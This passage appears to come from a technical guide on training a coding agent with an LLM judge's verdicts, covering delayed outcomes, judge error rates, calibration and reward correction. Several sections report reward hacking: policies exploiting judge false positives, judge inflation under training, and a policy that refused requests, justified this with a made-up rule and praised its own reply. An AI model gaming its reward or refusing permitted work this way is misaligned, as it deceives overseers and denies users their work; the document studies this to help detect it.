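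Yasui and colleagues instead weight each case by how likely its current label is to be complete. By day 7, half of the eventual reverts have happened, so each of the 20 seen so far counts twice, for a total of 40. Three quarters of the 80 unreverted changes will survive, so each counts as 0.75, for a total of 60. The weighted share of good changes is 60%, which is correct.

To compute the weights from old records, the program picks a past date, labels each case as it stood then, and checks how many labels have changed since. This assumes that enough time has passed for the late outcomes to arrive. On the public advertising data, weighting lowered the prediction error (log loss) from 0.408 to 0.393. The exponential delay model reached 0.399 and took 140 hours to train, compared with about 2 hours for weighting. In a two-week live test, weighting brought 31% more purchases for 28% more spending,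 because the unweighted model had been underestimating purchases and bidding too little. Weighting made no significant difference in offline tests on two campaigns with waiting periods of only one and three days.

All of these estimates use old delays to predict new ones. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) notes that methods for delayed feedback often assume a stable pattern of delays, but reinforcement learning changes the policy, which can change the delays. Suppose training removes the crude faults that maintainers spot within a week, so that only 10 of 40 bad changes are reverted by day 7. The old weight of 2 gives an estimate of 20 bad changes, half the true number. The policy then appears to have improved when its faults are only taking longer to surface. A sensible precaution is to use the weights for an early estimate and compare it with the fixed-window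 result once each week's changes reach day 30.

### Outcomes that the judge prevents or changes

So far the project has merged every change regardless of the judge's verdict. If the judge also acts as a gate, any change it rejects never reaches the maintainers, so it never gets an outcome. The developer can then count the bad changes that the judge passed, but can't tell how many good ones it blocked.

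Retraining on the passed changes alone can make the judge worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with an example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. There are two kinds of case, A (90%) and B (10%), and all of them are good. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises the score of B and lowers the score of A by the same amount. If every outcome were available, the best setting would be zero. But a model that starts slightly above zero accepts only B. Every accepted case turns out well, so retraining raises the number as far as it can go, and the model gives A its lowest possible score even though every A case is good. A real judge is more flexible, but retraining it on passed changes also provides no evidence about the ones it rejects.

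When a fixed gate blocks every change below a threshold, weighting can't correct for the missing outcomes, because none of those changes has an observed outcome to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail in this situation, even when the data include every relevant factor.

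Exempting a small random share of failed changes from rejection gives every failed change some chance of being observed. Suppose the judge passes 800 of 1,000 changes and fails 200, and the program sends a random 10% of the failed ones, or 20, to the maintainers anyway. If 8 of those survive, each represents 10 failed changes, so the judge wrongly failed about 80 good ones. If 560 of the passed changes also survive, the false negative rate is 80 / (560 + 80), or 12.5%. With only 20 exempt changes, the estimate of 80 could easily be off by 20, so the developer should pool several weeks of data before acting on it.

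The program must choose exempt changes at random and save the probability of exemption, because the weight is the inverse of that probability. Exempt changes should skip only the judge's gate and still go through the usual tests and human review. Agarwal and colleagues use the same principle on a larger scale, choosing the article at random for 33% of decisions on MSN. Where several reviewers or judges apply different standards, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers an alternative that relies on the fact that one may accept a case another would reject. How much can be learned this way depends on how much their decisions differ.

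A judge's verdicts can also alter the outcomes that do arrive. Suppose the judge fails 100 changes, 40 of which are good. If the maintainers see the verdicts and reject 20 of the good changes because of them, the record shows 80 bad changes instead of 60, and the judge appears to have been right 80% of the time. Verdicts can also make the judge look less accurate, because an engineer who reads a correct warning may fix the fault, and the change then survives as if the warning had been a mistake.

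Random exemption doesn't remove the verdict's influence on maintainers who still see it. The developer has to hide the verdict until the outcome is known, or at least record who saw it and when. Shahidi and colleagues could rule out this influence for 36 of their 43 evaluation changes because those changes predated the verdict's use in the workflow. If reviewers find the verdict useful and the team wants to keep showing it, the team can hide it for a random share of both passed and failed changes to get a clean comparison. For the failed changes, it can hide the verdict on the same sample it exempts.

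## Measure how far the judge disagrees with the outcomes

Once the outcomes of enough changes are known, the developer can count the judge's errors. Suppose 200 of the coding agent's changes have reached day 30. The maintainers merged all of them without seeing the judge's verdicts, then kept 120 and reverted 80.

| | Kept (good) | Reverted (bad) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 108 | 32 | 140 |
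| Judge failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

All the usual measures of disagreement follow from the four inner counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (108 + 48) / 200 | 0.78 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) | 0.52 |
| Scott's pi | (0.78 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) | 0.52 |
| False positive rate | 32 / 80 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 12 / 120 | 0.10 |
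| Mean overstatement | 140 / 200 − 120 / 200 | 0.10 |
| Share good among passed | 108 / 140 | 0.77 |
| Share good among failed | 12 / 60 | 0.20 |

### What each figure hides

The judge's raw agreement is 0.78, compared with 0.60 for a judge that passed every change. Kappa and pi account for such baselines by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. The judge passes 70% of changes and the maintainers keep 60%, so unrelated verdicts with the same rates would match with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52. Pi uses the average of the two rates, 0.65, for both the judge and the maintainers, so its chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. Kappa and pi differ noticeably only when the judge's pass rate is far from the share of changes that turn out good.

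Neither kappa nor pi shows the direction of the judge's errors. If we swapped the judge's verdicts and the outcomes in the table, agreement, kappa and pi would not change, but the judge would go from too lenient to too strict.

Kappa and pi also depend on the share of changes that are good. If 95% of a project's changes are good and the judge's two error rates stay the same, raw agreement rises to 0.89 but kappa falls to 0.29. A difference in kappa between two projects may therefore be due more to their shares of good changes than to the judges.

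The false positive and false negative rates avoid this problem because each uses only one kind of outcome, but this makes each sample smaller. Only 80 changes were bad, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.29 to 0.51.

A rate of 0.40 is realistic. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge code from 35 agent configurations on 250 real GitHub issues, and used the projects' own tests as the outcome. The median false positive rate across agents was 40% for GPT-6 Sol and about 66% for each of the other two. The median false negative rates were between 10% and 22%.

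How far to trust a single verdict depends on the share of changes that are good, as well as on the judge's error rates. In the table, 20% of the failed changes were good. In the project where 95% of changes are good, 76% of the changes the same judge failed would be good, because it would have many more good changes to fail by mistake. A judge can also miss most wrong answers and still be reliable when it fails one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined a language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems. Its fail verdicts were almost always right, but it caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers, so someone who looked only at the failed answers would have thought it an excellent judge.

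The mean overstatement is the judge's pass rate minus the true success rate. The judge wrongly passed 32 of the 200 changes and wrongly failed 12, so its mean overstatement is (32 − 12) / 200 = 0.10. The difference between verdict and outcome on a single change has variance (32 + 12) / 200 − 0.10² = 0.21, so the standard error of the mean is √(0.21 / 200) = 0.032 and the 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.16. False passes and false fails cancel in the mean, so a judge with 32 of each would have a mean overstatement of zero even though it was wrong about a third of the changes.

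All eight figures are calculated using the outcome as the standard, so the judge's errors include the effects of luck, missing information, and differences between what the judge and the outcome measure. In a customer-service test, Li found that GPT-6 Sol preferred the agent with the worse outcomes by 18 percentage points, when the other agent was 9 points better. The better agent kept breaking a procedural rule that the judge had been told to enforce but that did not count towards the outcome. It is worth reading some of the disagreements before calling them mistakes.

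### Why false positives matter most in training

If the judge wrongly fails one kind of good change, the policy writes it less often but can still find other good changes that pass. The policy writes more of any kind of bad change that the judge wrongly passes, and nothing in the reward discourages it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this on arithmetic problems by adding deliberate errors to a program that graded every answer correctly. When the program rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy dropped the format and reached about the same accuracy as with perfect grading, but later. When the program accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then got the same reward, and learning stalled.

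The worst results came from a grader that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When one word was used, the policy added it to its answers and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When another was used, the policy switched to a style of answer that happened to include the word but was nearly always wrong, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The initial false positive rate did not predict this, since it can be very low even before a total collapse because the policy rarely produces the triggering output until training rewards it.

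Random errors do much less damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flipped rewards at random in a programming task. With both error rates at 5%, the best average test score was 0.892. Raising only the false negative rate to 50% gave 0.896, and raising only the false positive rate to 50% gave 0.878. The score fell to 0.781 when both rates were 50% and the reward carried no information. These were single runs, so they don't establish that either kind of random error is worse.

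Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm from a judge's error depends mainly on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. The case against false positives is therefore strongest when they follow a pattern, as a language model's errors usually do. False negatives that follow a pattern can also do harm. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that they were the reward errors whose effects generalised. When several judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse.

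A developer should therefore sort the 32 false passes by kind. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. They multiplied two numbers measured before training:

exposure = how often the policy produces the faulty output × how often the judge passes it

Suppose 2% of the agent's changes have one fault, which the judge passes 90% of the time, and 10% have another, which it passes 40% of the time. The exposures are 0.018 and 0.040, so the policy would probably exploit the second fault first, although the judge is better at catching it.

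Exploitation occurred in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the fault with the highest exposure, which was also the fault with the highest false positive rate in only 6. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to exploitation. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one. Because the original policy very rarely produced the faulty outputs, the researchers had trained it to produce them more often. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which fault is exploited first, but weaker evidence of how often exploitation arises naturally.

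### Estimating the success rate of unresolved changes

Suppose the same policy has written another 10,000 changes that are too recent to have outcomes, and the judge passes 70% of them. The judge overstates success, so the true rate is probably lower. There are two standard ways to estimate it.

The Rogan–Gladen correction works backwards from the judge's error rates. If θ is the true success rate, the judge passes 90% of the good changes and 40% of the bad ones:

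pass rate = 0.90 · θ + 0.40 · (1 − θ)

Setting the pass rate to 0.70 and solving gives

θ = (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60

The denominator is Youden's J, the judge's pass rate for good outputs minus its pass rate for bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the outcome.

Prediction-powered inference uses the average error instead. It adds the mean residual from the resolved changes to the judge's mean on the unresolved ones. With raw verdicts in place of calibrated predictions, the mean residual is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, and the estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

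Simply counting the 200 resolved changes also gives 0.60. If they are a random sample of the policy's work, the only reason to involve the judge is to get a narrower interval, and the gain is small:

| Method | Estimate, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Count the 200 outcomes and ignore the judge | 0.60 ± 0.068 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.60 ± 0.109 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.60 ± 0.064 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.60 ± 0.058 |

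Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge. It divides by J, and dividing by 0.50 doubles any error in the estimated rates.

The tuned version gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = success rate in the resolved set + λ · (pass rate on unresolved changes − pass rate on resolved changes)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. When there are many unresolved changes, the best λ is close to the difference between the two shares in the first table, 0.77 − 0.20 = 0.57. In other words, one extra pass from the judge is worth 0.57 of a good outcome. (These two shares already form a simple calibration map.)

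The tuned interval is about √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the one from outcomes alone, where ρ is the correlation between verdict and outcome. Here ρ is 0.53, so the interval is only about 15% narrower. The 10,000 verdicts add about as much information as 80 more outcomes would. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of outcomes needed by more than half, however the developer combines verdicts and outcomes.

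Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two families in general. They proved that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no standard estimator based on the same data beats the tuned version in large samples. In their simulations, the tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the ordinary ones. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

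They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. They treated only a random 10% of the votes on each pair of models as known and had a language model judge the rest. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method, 0.35 to 0.44 with the ordinary one and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, whose widest interval covered almost every possible win rate. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 known votes alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges seem to have saved no human votes.

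Li's results for code are similar. With 80 tasks whose outcomes were known for two agents, tuning narrowed the interval for the difference between the agents by about 5%. Without tuning, the method made the interval wider than it would have been if the judge were ignored.

Rogan–Gladen is attractive, especially when each outcome takes a month, because a developer can measure the judge's error rates once and apply them to another policy with a different success rate, without waiting for that policy's outcomes.

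### When the policy changes

Now let the policy train on the judge's scores for a few weeks. The judge itself stays the same and passes 85% of the new changes, up from 70%. The developer doesn't want to wait for the outcomes and reuses the old measurements:

- Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates gives (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.90.
- The old shares of good changes give 0.85 × 0.771 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.69. The tuned method with its old data gives the same answer.
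- Subtracting the old overstatement of 0.10 gives 0.75.

All three suggest that the agent has improved from 0.60. But a month later, the maintainers have kept only 50% of the changes, which means the agent got worse.

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge still passes 40% of bad changes and 90% of good ones. This can't be true of the new policy. Of 200 new changes, 100 were good, and the judge passed 170. Even if it passed every good one, it also passed 70 of the 100 bad ones. If its false negative rate is still 0.10, it passed 90 good changes and 80 bad ones, so its false positive rate has doubled to 0.80.

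Using the old shares requires a different assumption, that passed and failed changes are each as likely to be good as they were before. On the same figures, 90 of the 170 passed changes are good, or 53% instead of 77%, and 10 of the 30 failed changes are good, or 33% instead of 20%.

Either assumption can be reasonable in other circumstances. Error rates may stay the same if the agent moves to easier tasks but makes the same kinds of mistake. The meaning of a verdict may stay the same if the agent shifts between kinds of work that the judge scores equally reliably. But if the pass rate changes, the two assumptions can't both hold for an imperfect judge. Training on the judge tends to break both, because training favours whatever passes, good or bad. The true value may then fall outside the range between the two estimates, and here it is below both.

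The mistake was to reuse a mean residual from a different policy, not to use prediction-powered inference. With a random sample of outcomes from the new policy, the method would correct the judge's new errors without any assumption about the old ones.

Li derived how large the Rogan–Gladen error is in such a case. If only the false positive rate has changed, the error is

(new false positive rate − old false positive rate) × share of bad outputs / old J

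In the example this is 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.50 = 0.40, the gap between the corrected estimate of 0.90 and the true rate of 0.50. The raw pass rate of 0.85 was wrong by only 0.35, so the correction increased the error. A small J magnifies the error caused by any shift in the judge's error rates.

This happens with real agents. Li took 20 pairs of agent configurations, mostly successive releases, and used each judge's error rates on the older one to correct its scores for the newer one. The correction raised the average error in the estimated difference from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5, and increased the error in 59 of 60 cases. One reason is that the judges passed more of the better agents' failed code. On the same issues, the pass rate for failed code was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Li didn't train any agent on these judges,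 so the false positive rate can evidently rise with ability alone.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same weakness with exam questions. On biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. When Fiedler used shared error rates to compare the two models, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing anything between them. That requires outcomes from each model, so sharing saves much less work.

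### Judges under training pressure

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that a judge's errors grew as a policy trained on its verdicts. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without an answer key. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou used the answer key only to measure true accuracy.

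After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had stayed at about 0.20. To check that the answers had changed, not the judge, Zhou had the original, untrained judge score answers from both rounds. On a sample of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers it passed rose from 0.65 to 0.89. This inflation disappeared when answers instead earned the reward by matching the answer key.

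The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the two error rates:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate

For the coding agent, the gap was 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10 before training and 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 afterwards. The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, the share of answers that are wrong, so it must be small for a policy that is nearly always right. Zhou had kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning. When allowed to reason, the model was right 84% of the time, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The large gap without reasoning is therefore a warning about tasks near the limit of the policy's ability, not a typical result for easy arithmetic.

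Other judges didn't solve the problem. A panel of three models from different developers, all of which had to agree, still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the policy learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted, and the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%.

Making the judge write down its own answer before any comparison did work. Zhou had told the judge to recompute the answer before deciding, but it still passed 72% of the wrong answers, apparently because seeing the policy's answer influenced its calculation. Writing its own answer first lowered that to 1.2%. The rate was about the same when the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer at all. When this last method supplied the reward, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. This prevented the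 inflation but left the policy's accuracy about the same.

The fix requires a judge that can solve the problem and a program that can compare answers. On programming tasks, committing to a solution before grading helped larger judges but made a very small one worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. The fix won't transfer directly to the coding agent, since two sound changes to a project rarely look alike, and writing one doesn't show the judge whether the maintainers will keep a different one.

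A more accurate judge also usually helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. Under the weaker judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge reduced this problem but didn't remove it. The judge in the first table has a raw agreement of 0.78, which would put it in the weaker judge's range.

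Agreement on fixed data can still be badly misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores. Some judges scored directly and others reasoned first. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is almost the same as Scott's pi for two raters and yes-or-no labels, and then trained policies on each judge.

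| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Policy's score from the standard after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.90 | Low |
| 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | 0.89 | High |
| 4 billion parameters, with reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| 4 billion parameters, with reasoning, but never shown the standard's own reasoning | 0.85 | Low |

The values in the agreement column did not predict which judges would succeed. Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge got rising scores from that judge, but its scores from the standard eventually fell. Using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the decline.

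The high scores did not reflect good answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the successful policies and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused the request, justified the refusal with a made-up rule, and added a favourable assessment of its own reply. Both the judge and the standard gave these replies high scores, and the standard still did so after the researchers rewrote its instructions to look for the trick. The trick also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

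The standard in this experiment was only another language model. Checking a judge against a stronger judge would have indicated success here, even though anyone who had asked for an essay would have noticed that the essay was missing. This is the best argument for waiting for real outcomes, even if only for a small sample.

### Measuring again on fresh outputs

A small sample can be enough. With 50 outcomes from the new policy, half of them good, the estimated success rate would be 0.50 ± 0.14, which rules out both 0.90 and 0.69. If the judge passed 20 of the 25 bad changes, its false positive rate would be 0.80 ± 0.16, clearly above the old 0.40. The developer should choose the sample at random from the policy's current work and let every change in it reach day 30.

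Even a prompt measurement describes the policy as it was 60 updates ago. Some warning signs appear sooner:

- The pass rate rises, but early reverts, weighted for the delay, don't become rarer.
- The Rogan–Gladen estimate goes above 1. With the old error rates, the judge would pass at most 90% of changes even if all of them were good, so a pass rate of 94% would give (0.94 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 1.08. Unless the sample is small, this means that the error rates have changed. In Li's comparisons, 35% of the corrected rates fell outside the range from 0 to 1.
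- A kind of fault that the judge is known to pass becomes more common. If a program can recognise the fault, the developer can count it on the day the agent writes the change.

The list of faults to count also needs updating. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the policy first exploited one fault, then switched to another that the judge passed more often. The second fault's exposure had been low before training.

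Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They found no training studies of agents that work through long tasks, so nobody knows how quickly a judge's error rates would change for a coding agent. The developer could start by measuring a new sample every week, and measure less often only if several samples in a row give the same rates.

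## Correct the reward that the policy receives

Once developers know how often the judge is wrong, they can adjust the reward to account for those errors. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly in order of how many true outcomes each one needs. The last column uses the running example, in which the maintainers kept 77% of the changes that the judge passed and 20% of those it failed.

| Method | Outcomes needed | Reward for a change the judge passed |
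|---|---|---|
| Calibration map | A few hundred, from earlier changes | 0.77 |
| Error-rate correction | The same | 1.2 |
| Residual correction | Also those of a random share of the changes in training | 0.77 without an outcome; with one, 1.69 if kept and −2.31 if reverted |
| Second update | Eventually, those of all changes in training | 1 at once, then a further −1 if reverted |
| Score bands | Those of all changes, before training on them | About 1 if kept, about 0 if reverted |

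### Calibration maps

A calibration map replaces the judge's score with the share of similarly scored changes that turned out well. With only two verdicts, a pass earns 0.77 and a fail earns 0.20. A judge that gives graded scores allows a finer map. Suppose the same judge scored the 200 resolved changes from 1 to 5 and passed those with at least 3:

| Judge's score | Changes | Kept | Share kept | Calibrated reward |
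|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 35 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 50 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The last column comes from isotonic regression, which chooses the rewards that minimize squared error against the outcomes, provided that a higher score never gets a lower reward. Changes scored 4 did slightly worse than changes scored 3, probably by chance, so the method pools the two groups and gives both a reward of 65 / 90 = 0.72. Pooling preserves the average, so the mean reward over the 200 changes is still 0.60, the true success rate.

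If four attempts at one task score 5, 4, 3 and 2, the raw scores give group-normalised advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. After calibration, the advantages are +0.96, +0.36, +0.36 and −1.68. The policy no longer gains anything by raising its score from 3 to 4, and it is penalised more for work that scores 2.

Isotonic regression can't repair a judge that gives its highest scores to worse work, because it never reverses the order of the scores. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, therefore recommend first using a flexible model to combine the score with other features, such as the length of the answer, and then calibrating the result with isotonic regression. Including length improved their rankings, because judges often prefer longer answers regardless of quality. For the coding agent, the size of the change would be an obvious feature to add.

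The idea comes from the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in 2019. They use older data that contain both several quick measurements and a slow outcome to predict the outcome from the measurements, then use that prediction for new cases until their outcomes are known. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out the two assumptions this needs. Surrogacy means that, among cases with the same quick measurements, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome. Comparability means that the measurements predict the outcome equally well in the old and the new data. In training, the treatment is the policy update. If the updated policy writes changes that score 4 but survive less often than the old ones that scored 4, the map overestimates their survival.

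Landesberg and Narayan tested calibration on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, answered by five policies. A cheap judge scored every answer, and the more expensive ratings from GPT-5 served as the outcome. With GPT-5 ratings for 5% of the prompts, the calibrated scores ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly. Across all the sample sizes and label shares they tried, the average was 94%. Confidence intervals computed from the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration map contained it about 95% of the time.

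They also proposed an audit for each new policy. The developer obtains outcomes for a small sample of the policy's answers and checks whether the mean residual is zero. Three of the policies passed. One that was designed to be unhelpful failed with a mean residual of −0.31, which means the map overestimated the outcomes of its answers by 0.31 on average, so the method did not report a value for that policy.

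This is good evidence that a few hundred labels can calibrate a judge for comparing policies. It is weaker evidence for training, because nobody trained a policy on the calibrated scores, and a GPT-5 rating is available as quickly as the judge's. A deliberately unhelpful policy is easier to detect than one that has slowly learned to produce what the judge scores highly. The audit can miss errors that average out, although checking residuals separately for low and high scores helps.

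Persson and colleagues compared raw and calibrated model predictions with readers' actual clicks in 417 experiments by the news site Upworthy. Each experiment randomly showed readers either a headline phrased as a question or another headline for the same article. Question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predicted click rates implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. A linear calibration raised this to 48%, and more flexible calibrations raised it to 62% and 68%. The remaining gap could be due to chance, but even the best calibrated predictions may really have missed about a third of the effect.

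Part of the shortfall came from randomness in the model's answers. If random variation between answers is as large as the real variation between headlines, a linear calibration recovers half of the effect from a single answer and 83% from the average of five. A developer should average several scores from the judge before fitting the calibration, and average the same number in training.

The question put to the judge also matters. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a judge rated how clearly Upworthy headlines told readers what they would get. Across 183 headline changes, differences in this rating explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even after correction for measurement noise. Calibration would turn such a rating into a nearly constant reward, which would keep the policy from learning the wrong thing but leave it little to learn from. It would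 be better to ask the judge how likely the maintainers are to keep a code change than to ask for a general opinion of the code.

### Error-rate correction

A calibrated reward is right on average for each score, but it blurs the difference between good and bad work. In the running example, good changes earn 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.71 on average, and bad ones earn 0.4 × 0.77 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.43. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a reward that restores the full difference:

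reward = (verdict − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

The verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the denominator is Youden's J. With a false positive rate of 0.40 and a false negative rate of 0.10, J is 0.50. A pass earns (1 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 1.2, and a fail earns (0 − 0.40) / 0.50 = −0.8. The averages are then

- for good work, 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−0.8) = 1
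- for bad work, 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0

These are the rewards a perfect judge would give, but the correction adds noise. A pass and a fail are now 2 apart instead of 1, and they would be 11 apart with a J of 0.09, which Fiedler measured for one judge on biology questions.

Cai and colleagues also give a forward variant, which multiplies each output's update by a weight instead of estimating its reward. The weight is the false negative rate for a pass (here 0.10) and the false negative rate minus 1 for a fail (here −0.90). Good work gets an average weight of 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0, and bad work gets 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.90 = −0.50. The variant therefore discourages bad work and, on average, neither encourages nor discourages good work. It doesn't need the false positive rate and never divides by J.

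Both forms assume that the judge has the same error rates on every kind of output. Suppose a quarter of the bad changes come with a confident summary, and the judge passes 85% of these but only 25% of the other bad changes. The overall false positive rate is still 0.40. The corrected reward for a bad change with a confident summary averages 0.85 × 1.2 − 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.90, almost as much as for good work. Other bad changes average −0.30. The average over all bad changes is zero, as intended, but the policy still learns to write confident summaries for bad code.

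Separate error rates for each kind of change would remove this bias, but they may show that the judge is nearly useless for one kind. If the judge passes 90% of good changes that have a confident summary and 85% of bad ones, J for that kind is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The corrected reward is then 3 for a pass and −17 for a fail. The policy learns very little from a reward this noisy, so the developer needs real outcomes for these changes.

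### What group normalisation cancels

Error-rate correction multiplies the verdict by a positive number and adds a constant. If the trainer then computes group-normalised advantages, the correction disappears. With μ and σ as before, let r be an output's original reward, and let the corrected reward of every output in the group be

u = a · r + b, with a > 0

The new mean is aμ + b, so each output's distance from the mean is a(r − μ). The new standard deviation is aσ, because adding b doesn't change the spread. The new advantage is therefore

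a(r − μ) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ

which is the old advantage. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 become 1.2, 1.2, −0.8, −0.8. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1, just as before. (Trainers usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which makes a negligible difference.)

Error-rate correction, in both its forms, therefore has no effect whenever one pair of error rates covers the whole group. A calibration map also has no effect if the judge only passes or fails work, because a map from two values is always linear, in this case 0.20 + 0.57 × verdict. A curved map of graded scores still has an effect, as it did for the attempts with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2. So do residual correction, the second update and score bands, because they can give different rewards to two changes with the same verdict.

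Cai and colleagues point out this problem and avoid it by dividing by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's σ. In the forward variant, they also don't subtract the group's mean.

Even without normalisation, the correction changes only the size of the average update if the error rates are the same for every output. Adding the same constant to every reward has no effect on the average update, because raising the probability of some outputs must lower that of others. Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the size of the update but not its direction, so the raw verdicts already push the policy in the right direction on average. The size can still matter when tasks differ. If J is 0.8 in one repository and 0.4 in another, raw verdicts give the second repository half the influence it should have relative to the first, and correcting each separately restores the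 balance. The correction also restores the balance between the reward and the penalty that many trainers use to keep the policy close to its starting point.

Schultzberg shows the same thing for comparing two versions of a product. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones, and the new version really produces 2 percentage points more good answers. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured improvement is 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign. If it passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, and 65% of the new answers are good, the measured result is a decline of 0.25 points. Correcting both versions with the same error rates would change the 1.7 to the true 2.0, but it would also change the −0.25 to about −0.29, which still has the wrong sign and is further from the truth.

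### What the error-rate experiments found

Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks. The usual reward came from a rule-based program that often rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. They estimated the program's false negative rate by having a second model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

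| Model | Untrained | Program's verdicts | Second model as the judge | Program, with rejections rechecked | Program, with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

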